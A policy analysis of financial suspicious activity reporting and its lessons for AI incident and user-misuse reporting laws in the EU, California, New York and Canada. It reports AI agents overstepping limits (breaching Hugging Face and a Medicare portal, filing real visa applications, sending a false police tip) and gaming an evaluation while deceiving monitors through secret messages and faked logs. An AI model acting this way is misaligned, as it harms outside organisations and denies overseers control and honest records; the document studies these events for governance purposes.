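Law enforcement officials can use SARs without reading most of them, because they can search for the relevant ones electronically. Several told GAO in 2020 that this was why the large volume did not worry them. The FBI compares the whole database with its open cases every month and emails any matches to the agents concerned, so even a SAR that nobody has opened can reach the right person.

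A search that finds no reports can also be informative. One agency told GAO that if a financial institution has filed no cash reports, its controls may be weak.

GAO's 2024 study offers the best evidence on how often law enforcement opens old reports, although it covers cash reports. Firms filed 167 million of them between fiscal 2014 and 2023, and law enforcement opened 5.4% through FinCEN's search portal during that period. Agencies opened 5.7% of reports within three years of filing and 6.6% within five. For reports filed in fiscal 2014, the oldest group, the share reached 7.6% after nine years. Agencies do open some old reports, but the share rose by only about two percentage points between year three and year nine. This comparison is approximate because the groups cover different filing years.

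The 5.4% figure applies only to cash reports, not to SARs. Cash reports require no suspicion, and most of the transactions in them are lawful. Before a SAR is filed, someone has judged that something looks wrong, which is probably one reason agencies had viewed at least 60% of SARs.

Access records are also an imperfect measure of use. An agent can read parts of a cash report on the search results screen without being recorded as opening it. The portal also allows a user to download up to 5,000 reports at once, and each counts as accessed even if the user looks at none of them. The records can be misleading for cash reports that name more than 50 parties. Agencies accessed 52% of these in fiscal 2023, compared with 2.3% of all cash reports. Reports with more names match more searches, but some officials said that such reports are hard to interpret and tend to produce false matches.

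A better test is what an investigator would have done without the report. SARs and cash reports seem to differ on this test. In the 2024 survey, 64% of agencies said they could have used SARs in place of cash reports with similar efficiency. In the 2020 survey, 47% of personnel said they could not have obtained the information in Bank Secrecy Act reports from another source. These answers are opinions, but they are more direct evidence of what the reports contribute than click counts are.

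Keeping unread reports is worthwhile if the occasional useful one justifies the cost of the rest. FinCEN's figures imply that a cash report costs the filer about $3.40, but several banks and credit unions told GAO that it cost them between $10 and $81. If agencies open one in 19 reports through the portal, filers spend about $63 for each report opened on FinCEN's figures, or roughly $185 to $1,500 on the institutions' own. That could be worth paying for a report that helps in a drug trafficking case. These figures exclude the harm to the people in the database, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

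### How many reports are defensive

The share of reports sent mainly to protect the filer is harder to establish than the share that is useful, because it depends on motive. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from the Law Commission (2019), which reviews the law of England and Wales. Its researchers read a sample of reports and judged whether their contents met the legal test.

UK firms filed 463,938 SARs in the year to March 2018, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Suspicious Activity Reports*. Most were "required disclosures", in which someone at a regulated firm reports that they suspect another person of laundering money. The other 22,691 were "authorised disclosures", in which the filer asks for consent to deal with property that may come from crime. The National Crime Agency then has seven days to decide. The Law Commission's sample contained 536 authorised disclosures and 100 required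 ones.

Mayer Brown's *UK money laundering and the future of SARs* (2019) reports that 15% of the sampled suspicious activity reports did not show enough to meet even the test of suspicion. Ropes & Gray's *Anti-money laundering law commission proposes reforms to the SARs regime* (2019) notes that only 52.4% set out reasonable grounds for the suspicion. UK law did not require the grounds to be reasonable, so many of the remaining reports were lawful even though they gave little support for the suspicion.

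The 15% can't be applied to all UK reports, because authorised disclosures made up 84% of the sample but only 5% of the year's SARs. Firms that file authorised disclosures want permission for a particular transaction and protection from prosecution, so they have a strong reason to file on a weak suspicion. But a firm that needs an answer within a week may also describe the facts more carefully than usual. The rate among ordinary SARs could therefore be higher or lower than 15%. Mayer Brown extrapolates the finding to 4,121 unnecessary reports, which is 15% of about 27,000, close to the number of authorised disclosures.

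A report that fails the legal test was not necessarily filed defensively. Mayer Brown attributes the poor reports partly to fear of criminal liability and partly to confusion about what the law requires, and either cause may produce the same report. A thin report also doesn't mean that the customer is innocent, because the Law Commission's readers judged the text without investigating the people in it.

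Intelligence units regard defensive filing as a problem. *Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026), published by the Egmont Group, their international association, lists defensive or poor-quality reports among the recurring weaknesses of less effective national systems. It finds the problem particularly outside the financial sector and concludes that such reports reduce a unit's ability to produce intelligence that police can act on. It does not quantify the problem.

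There is therefore strong evidence that banks have an incentive to file defensively. Bankers admit to the practice, and the penalties encourage it, as Takáts's model predicts. The evidence on how many SARs are defensive is weak, and no good study supports a precise share such as half or nine-tenths.

### Whether fewer reports would do

If most reports go unused, governments could ask for fewer. For GAO's 2020 study, FinCEN used reports from 2018 to estimate how much higher dollar thresholds would reduce filings. Raising the threshold for cash reports from $10,000 to $20,000 would have cut the number banks filed by 65%, but raising the SAR threshold from $5,000 to $10,000 would have cut banks' SARs by only 21%.

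The difference exists because cash reports cluster just above their threshold, while most SARs involve larger sums. Even 21% may be too high, because banks can voluntarily file below the threshold, and did so more than 44,000 times in 2018. Three industry associations doubted that a higher threshold would save banks much money, since banks would still have to monitor and research suspicious activity.

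The estimate also implies that inflation cannot account for the near doubling of SARs since 2018. Treasury set the $5,000 threshold in 1996, and inflation makes it easier to cross each year. But if halving the threshold's real value adds only about a quarter to the number of SARs, the much smaller fall in its value since 2018 would add less than that.

All six federal agencies that GAO interviewed had concerns about raising the SAR threshold. Officials argued that fewer reports would mean fewer leads and fewer matches when they searched for a suspect. Some added that the type of activity can matter more than the amount of money, because terrorist attacks and human trafficking often involve small payments. One official, however, said he usually set his searches to ignore SARs near the threshold.

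Data on which cash reports get opened gives the agencies some support. In fiscal 2023, they opened 3.4% of reports on sums above $50,000 and 2.2% of those on smaller sums. Because agencies are not much more interested in large transactions, a higher threshold would remove many reports without greatly improving the average quality of the rest. GAO nevertheless recommended that FinCEN study which kinds of cash reports agencies rarely open, then reduce the number of unused reports by raising the threshold or widening the exemptions.

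Jensen and colleagues approached the question from the other end and asked whether countries that collect more reports convict more launderers. They compared the number of reports in each EU country from 2006 to 2014 with its average yearly convictions for money laundering over the following three years, both per head of population. In the simplest version of the analysis, more reports went with more convictions, but with diminishing returns. The relationship had the form

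convictions = *a* × (reports)^*b*,

with *b* below 1. If *b* were 0.5, for example, a country that doubled its reports would get about 41% more convictions.

The relationship between reports and convictions held when the researchers compared each country only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as the wording of national laws. But reports and convictions had both been rising across Europe. Once the researchers also accounted for this common trend, countries whose reports grew unusually fast did not see a statistically significant rise in convictions.

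This is a reason not to treat the number of reports as a measure of success, as international evaluations of anti-laundering systems have done. It is weaker evidence that extra reports achieve nothing, because the data cover only a few years, with gaps, and countries define reports differently. Laundering convictions are also only one possible benefit. US investigators use SARs in fraud and drug cases too, and a report may help to recover stolen money without any conviction. A later GAO review found that US federal agencies still lacked a consistent way to track the results of their work against illicit finance, so better US data may be slow to come.

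### What carries over to AI companies

If governments required AI companies to report dangerous users, a few companies would probably send most of the reports, as a few banks do now. One company could then change the national total overnight by adjusting a classifier. Officials would need to know about such adjustments before drawing conclusions from a trend.

The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey reviewed about 16 million automated alerts in 2017 and filed one SAR for every 25 alerts. They employed more than 14,000 people on this and related compliance work. An AI company that screens conversations with software will face a similarly large number of alerts, and how many reports it files will depend on how thoroughly its staff or AI agents investigate the alerts first.

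The argument for keeping unread reports applies much less well to AI services, because it depends on knowing who the customer is. US banks must verify a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, so an agent who searches for a name years later has a good chance of finding the right person. Many AI services require only an email address to open an account. A vague report about an anonymous user is unlikely to match anything later, so any use it has would probably come soon after filing.

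Investigators also tend to have more time to act on bank reports than on AI reports. Laundering usually requires repeated transactions, which gives them time to build a case, and stolen money can sometimes be stopped in transit. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in thefts to a FinCEN rapid response programme, whose partners froze half of the money. An AI company can close a user's account, but it cannot take back instructions the user has already read.

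A bank transfer is an act that investigators can check against records at both ends, but a conversation may have no second record to show what the user meant. It may also contain medical worries, political opinions or confessions that have nothing to do with any crime. An unnecessary report would therefore expose more about an innocent person than most SARs do, which weakens the case for collecting reports in case they prove useful.

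Banks are also harder to avoid than AI companies. Large sums of money nearly always pass through a regulated firm at some point, but anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight AI model and run it without any company seeing the conversation. Strict reporting by the main AI companies could push the most careful offenders towards such models and leave the companies reporting mostly careless or harmless users. Officials told GAO that criminals who try to avoid bank reports, for instance by splitting up cash deposits, are often easier to catch because they create suspicious patterns, but a user who switches to a private model leaves no such pattern.

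A legislature can cut the number of cash reports by 65% by raising the dollar threshold, but it has no obvious equivalent scale for how dangerous an AI conversation is. The volume of misuse reports would depend on how the reporting requirement is worded and how cautiously each company interprets it.

US banking also has a channel that works in the opposite direction, and AI companies could copy it more easily. Under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, investigators with credible evidence against a person can ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they have matching accounts or transactions. In fiscal 2025, investigators sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and received 64,259 positive responses, more than nine per person. Because investigators already suspect the people they ask about, the base rate of wrongdoing is far higher than among customers in general. The channel cannot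 uncover people nobody suspects, and it works only for companies that know who their users are.

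## Which AI incidents should trigger a report

A US bank's duty to report a customer begins at $5,000, which any clerk can check. Lawmakers have no similar scale for AI incidents, so most require a developer to report only once its system has killed or injured someone, or done very serious damage. In 2026, AI agents got into other organisations' systems several times without causing harm on that scale, and their developers often had no clear duty to tell anyone.

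### The legal tests

The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". As Sidhu and colleagues set out, Article 3(49) defines one as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
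- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider has 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear on how severe an incident has to be. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

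A voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets fixed deadlines for the Article 55 duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes them as tiered by severity. They match the deadlines in Article 73, except that the code also gives developers that have signed it 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category the Act's definition does not mention.

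California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
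- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The developer has 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

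New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version tied reportable incidents to the risk of a "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but the final text adopts California's definition. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, so a company that must report in both states will in practice work to New York's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* also lists Illinois as a state with incident reporting for frontier AI.

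All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, which may be long after it happened. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised the delay, but most of it came before anyone at the company knew about the tip, so even a 72-hour deadline would have changed little.

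### Three events of 2026

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was an early test of these definitions. It began during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, and the agents were apparently trying to steal the answers. At a legislative hearing in August, a deputy director of Cal OES said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

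The official's conclusion is debatable. Nobody died or was injured, so most of the definition doesn't apply. But outside investigators found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. The exemption for tests may not apply, because OpenAI meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. The remaining question is whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

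In June, an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The third event was milder. During tests in May and August, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed a total of 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

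In October, three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary guidance with a different test. As Hoefer explains, it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and thereby compromises the limits or oversight its operator had put in place. An incident can qualify even if no outsider is harmed. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, it is not primarily a control incident.

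The table applies the tests to the three events. Only California's verdict on Hugging Face and OpenAI's notification to the EU are on record. The other entries are inferences from the wording of each test.

| Event | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, and New York from 2027 | US voluntary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | OpenAI notified the AI Office | Below the threshold, according to Cal OES; New York uses the same definition | Control incident |
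| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | Arguable, as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code | Probably not reportable, with no known death or injury | Probably a control incident |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | Probably not reportable, with no serious harm | Probably not reportable | Probably a control incident |

California's test depends almost entirely on what happened to people or property, and the federal test on what the agent did. So the visa applications can count as an incident under the federal guidance, while a break-in at another company falls below California's threshold.

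Lawyers disagree about whether EU law covered the Hugging Face breach. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, doubts that it did, based on three definitions in the EU AI Act. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. A model that escapes from an internal test may therefore fall outside the Act. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models may be covered even if they are never released to the public. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the breach was reportable but future incidents may not be.

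OpenAI's behaviour suggests that it reads the duty narrowly. According to Euractiv, it did not file reports on two other events. In one, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, independent researchers said that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws there. The AI Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about the summer's incidents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission's work on these incidents as questioning, not penalties.

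### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether reporting criteria catch the incidents they should. They designed a flowchart and put ten incidents through it. The flowchart decides whether an incident needs an international response, which is a higher bar than whether a company should report it to its own government. It has eight criteria:

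1. **Causation:** AI helped to cause the incident, with a stated level of confidence.
2. **Scope:** no legal exclusion applies, such as one for military systems.
3. **Immediate escalation:** a model gave help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone stole its weights, or its developer lost control of it. Any of these is enough, even if no harm has followed yet.
4. **Pattern:** the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, in which case assessors judge them together.
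5. **Harm:** the harm belongs to a recognised category and reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale.
6. **Spread:** containing the incident requires several countries to cooperate.
7. **Irreversibility:** permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. **Near miss:** a narrowly avoided incident revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

An incident can be classified as "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if it needs shared information or other support, or "discard" if it needs no international response.

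| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage with an AI coding tool; mass production of sexualised deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; a cluster of Russian influence campaigns; propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent's public attack on a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed; military targeting; an AI company's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

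The flowchart worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to an AI system, such as the espionage campaign. The school shooting case failed the first criterion because AI had not caused the attack. OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the user's violent conversations, so the alleged failure was in misuse reporting. No definition of an AI incident would have covered this, so such cases need a separate rule about reporting users.

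The deepfake and psychological harm cases were harder to classify. Each image or conversation scored too low on its own, and the cases qualified for escalation only because the fourth criterion let assessors consider the images or conversations together. Even then, neither case reached level 4 in any category of harm when the researchers applied the scale strictly. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining those scores. The two "escalate" results therefore depended partly on the researchers' judgement that the harm was obviously severe.

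Gomez and colleagues trace missed cases to gaps in definitions and data. A trigger needs definitions of harm, and those definitions need data that somebody holds. Until somebody defines emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, nobody can score it or set a workable threshold for it. The paper finds four resulting weaknesses in current law. Most triggers require confirmed harm, even for risks where that is too late. They also treat each incident in isolation, use thresholds that a company cannot test against its own data, and cover discrete events when some harms are continuous.

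This list of gaps is useful, but the study can't be used to estimate how often the laws miss incidents. The researchers tested their own flowchart on ten cases they had chosen, with no independent list of right answers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in the rules of countries without a leading AI developer, including the lack of any duty to report near misses. Schwab worked on both studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the teams had been unconnected.

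### Near misses and internal use

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research institute GovAI, recommends widening the duty to report so that developers must also report near misses and incidents that their models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes that although several jurisdictions already had reporting duties, the public learned of the summer's events from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own announcements.

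The case for covering internal use is strong. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, explains that developers run their most capable models in-house first. Anthropic had one such model, Mythos Preview, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During that time a developer is still finding out what its model will do. Both the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications came out of tests, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers during a test does the company just as much harm as it would in ordinary use.

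Near misses are more contentious because of their number. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published an account of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during its tests. It had recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. At that rate, a developer that carried out 1,000 similar runs a year would have about 1,900 events to report. The institute's runs may not be typical, but the figure gives some idea of the scale. By comparison, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in all of 2025, few enough that an agency could read every report. Most of the extra work created by a duty to report every incident, however small, would come from events inside companies that never reach the news.

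Companies already struggle with the volume of alerts. Sidhu and colleagues point out that automated monitors produce large numbers of them, which people then have to check. If a company had to report every alert that might have led to harm, it could leave the checking to the authority, which would find it harder because it would know far less about the system.

The definition of a near miss matters because a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a bomb has, in a loose sense, avoided an incident, and a popular chatbot may do this many times a day. The US guidance counts an event as a near miss if it created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Gomez and colleagues' eighth criterion is narrower, because the event must also reveal a weakness that others share. A refusal doesn't meet this criterion, since the safeguard worked. An agent that got past two safeguards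 before a third stopped it would qualify if other developers relied on the same safeguards.

Even a good definition is hard to enforce, because outsiders rarely see near misses and the chance of discovery is therefore low. Under the rule for self-reporting (*qF* > *c* + *s*), a company facing a $1 million fine, a 1% chance of discovery and a $200 filing cost would stay silent about any near miss whose disclosure would cost it more than a further $9,800. A legal duty to report may therefore add little unless companies also have some protection when they report. GovAI proposes a pilot of such protection.

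The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, treats early findings from a company's internal attack tests as material for voluntary and often informal exchanges with government, separate from formal incident reports. This keeps the number of reports down but lets the company choose what to tell the government. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported in August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 amended "to expand safeguards".

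Some risks justify a mandatory report before any harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues propose three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. Suppose a model gives a user real help with a biological weapon. The developer can see the conversation but not what the user does next, and by the time anyone confirms harm, it is too late to act. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Such events should be rare, so reporting them would add little volume.

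California's present threshold has the opposite problem. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The threshold generates very little evidence because it excludes the main incidents of the year. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Cal OES's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). That report may be short if developers have applied the threshold as the state's officials do.

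### Lists and general standards

A legislature can list the events that companies must report, or set a general standard and leave companies to apply it. California has mostly chosen a list, while the EU uses broad categories such as "serious harm to property".

A list is easier to apply and enforce, but it can miss events that nobody foresaw. SB 53 covers stolen weights and loss of control only if someone is hurt, and it has no item for an agent that breaks into another company. Its high thresholds, 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, leave another gap. Gomez and colleagues imagine a cyber breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm. Such a breach could be serious and still fall far below both thresholds.

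A general standard covers incidents that nobody anticipated, but someone has to interpret it. Before a developer can report a breach of fundamental rights, for example, it has to work out which EU obligations apply, what would violate each one and how a violation would show up in its own data. Official definitions may come slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares the term "critical safety incident" with a 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of what companies had to report four years after Congress passed it.

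Vague wording leads banks to report more, but a developer unsure whether its own incident was "serious" has a strong incentive to decide it was not. OpenAI told the EU about one of three known events, which is consistent with that incentive, although the company may have believed the other two were minor. Incident reports therefore need more precise triggers than misuse reports do.

Triggers can be precise without being as extreme as California's. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, uses moderate thresholds. They include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in at least two member states, and costs above €100,000. A firm can check most of these within a day or two. AI law could use the same method, though some of the measures fit badly. The Hugging Face breach, for example,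 mattered less for its cost than for what it revealed about the agents.

For agents, the list of triggers could include any case where a model acted on a real system outside the company without authorisation. This would cover most of the 2026 cases, including the Hugging Face breach, the Medicare breach, the visa applications and the false police tip, and a company could usually tell from its logs whether a model had done this. But the UK institute's 19 events were of much the same kind, so this trigger would also bring in many minor cases. A separate general clause could cover unforeseen incidents as serious as those on the list.

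No reporting trigger for developers will catch every incident, because a developer that has released a model's weights cannot see what other people's copies do. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law depends too heavily on the companies that train the largest models. They want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain, including to the businesses that deploy agents. This would reach incidents that developers never hear about, but it would impose the duty on many small firms with no compliance staff, so Matias and Zhang also call for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

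### Periodic totals and tolerance limits

An authority could require an individual report for each serious event and periodic totals for the rest, so that it learns about minor events without receiving a separate report on each one. For example, a developer might state that in 1,000 evaluation runs its agents left the test environment 40 times, reached an outside system six times and altered data there once. The data alteration would get its own report, and the other events would appear only as counts.

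Totals are better than individual reports for some purposes. Nineteen separate reports from the UK institute would not show how often its agents misbehaved, whereas "19 events in ten runs" gives a rate that an analyst can track over time. But the company grades its own events, so it can hide a serious one by counting it as minor, and a total lacks the detail needed to detect this. The company would have to keep the logs behind each count so that an investigator could check a sample.

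California already requires large developers to send the state periodic summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* gives the schedule as every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable one. The summaries don't include counts of actual incidents, but the legislature could add them without creating a new system.

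Adding incidents together also helps with harms that are small individually. Gomez and colleagues cite the deepfakes that users made with the image generator Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 on the five-level scale, but millions together would score 4 or 5. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for combining events. DORA requires financial firms to combine incidents that share a root cause, and a similar rule for AI would turn thousands of complaints about one faulty safeguard into one report.

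Some harms never form a distinct incident. According to figures from OpenAI that Gomez and colleagues cite, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Because this has no start or end point, a rule requiring a report whenever harm is present would apply permanently, and limiting the rule to distinct events would exclude this kind of harm entirely.

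Gomez and colleagues suggest tolerance limits, which banks already use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and escalates when losses exceed a set level. An AI company would measure the rate of a harm continuously and report when it rose abnormally. Developers must first agree on categories of harm and then monitor them continuously before someone can set the limits. Agreeing on categories is already difficult. Anthropic has studied 1.5 million conversations for signs that its model might disempower users, and found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000. OpenAI measured an overlapping but different category, so nobody can compare the two companies' rates.

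Tolerance limits suit frequent, low-level harms, but rare, grave events still need individual reports because chance changes their counts by a much larger proportion. If users were independent of one another, chance alone would typically move a weekly count of 500,000 by only about 700 in either direction. A rise of 5,000, or 1%, would almost certainly not be due to chance, though a change to the classifier that does the counting might have caused it. But if a type of incident happens four times a quarter on average, chance will produce six or more in about one quarter out of five. A limit of six would therefore raise a false alarm almost once a year, and a much higher limit would miss real deterioration.

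A limit based only on change would also allow today's level of harm to continue indefinitely. If the proportion of users at risk stayed at 0.07%, no report would ever be due, so a regulator would need to set an absolute ceiling as well. Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed definitions and limits, each developer will in effect choose its own baseline.

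## When a company should report a user to the authorities

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a user from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Employees discussed what to do and banned the account, but did not call the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people, six of them children.

The employees were applying OpenAI's standard for a referral, an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted by the law professor Michael Geist in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. OpenAI concluded that the account did not meet this standard. That may have been right under the standard's wording, since the attack was still about eight months away.

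A report to the police might not have changed anything. Robert Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, points out that the police already knew the shooter well. Officers had made several mental-health calls to the home and had seized firearms there, which the lawful owner then petitioned to get back. Doctors had hospitalised the shooter involuntarily more than once.

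In September 2026, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, according to *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija, 2026). If so, the case involved both a dangerous user and a failure of OpenAI's own system, and reporting the user to the authorities might have exposed that failure.

### New criteria and 200 referrals

After the attack, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI executives, and the justice minister said the government would regulate if the company did not change. Diab recounts that in early March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to set up a direct line to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), get outside advice on high-risk cases and review old cases again. In April he told the town he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

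A few days later OpenAI described its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it alongside the user's other activity. A small number of cases then go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which is nearly the old standard. But it now calls its criteria flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the timing to a chatbot. So the change is mostly in how much evidence reviewers want, which outsiders cannot judge from the wording.

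In a post on 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. The post did not give the countries, the agencies, the number of arrests or a figure for any earlier quarter (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), so nobody outside the company can tell whether the new criteria raised the number. OpenAI will publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not said which figures it will contain.

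According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company received 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026 and sent 126,597 child-safety reports through a separate channel. OpenAI now contacts the police about violence far more often than the police contact it in an emergency, but these referrals are still rare compared with its child-safety reports.

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to news stories about two cases. One is a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other involves a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans, over two months, to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet. He was therefore arrested in June,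 so the referral came before the quarter OpenAI was reporting on. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but two news stories cannot show how many of the 200 reports were justified.

### What Canada's bill would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), on 10 June 2026. The bill would create a Digital Safety Act, and section 58 of that act sets out the test for contacting the police. The test covers content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that somebody will do something that "would cause death or serious bodily harm to another individual".

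This standard is much lower than OpenAI's. The danger doesn't have to be imminent, the victim can be anyone, and the person reading the conversation only has to suspect a risk. The standard resembles the "reason to suspect" test under which US financial firms file millions of reports a year.

The bill does not, however, require anyone to report such content. A chatbot company would have to tell a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, what criteria and processes it uses, "if any", to decide when to notify the police. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. Companies would also have to state how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The published version would leave out the circumstances and anything that could prejudice an investigation.

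Section 51 imposes a firmer duty, but toward the user. If someone tells a chatbot that they intend to kill or seriously injure a person, including themselves, the chatbot must interrupt the conversation and direct them to a crisis service staffed by humans. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*, the bill would not make companies search their services for harmful content, but a chatbot can interrupt at the right moment only if software checks every message. The company could then have a record of everyone who triggered an interruption, and after an attack people would ask why it had told nobody.

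Much depends on regulations that do not exist yet. Section 52 lets regulations add measures for users who express violent intentions, and its wording looks broad enough to include a duty to call the police. Regulations will also set how many users a chatbot must have before the law applies to it. In testimony published as *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), Geist counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to be made by the cabinet and 31 by the Commission.

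By 5 December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The committee will turn to amendments in the new year, and the government has the majority to choose which ones pass. The debate has centred on a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and on the definition of hate, with much less attention to police referrals. Even after the bill passes, the regulator may need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. An opposition MP attributed that estimate to the government, as reported by Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*

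Other legislation could move separately. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but he didn't make clear whether he meant this bill. British Columbia's attorney general has asked for a change to the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

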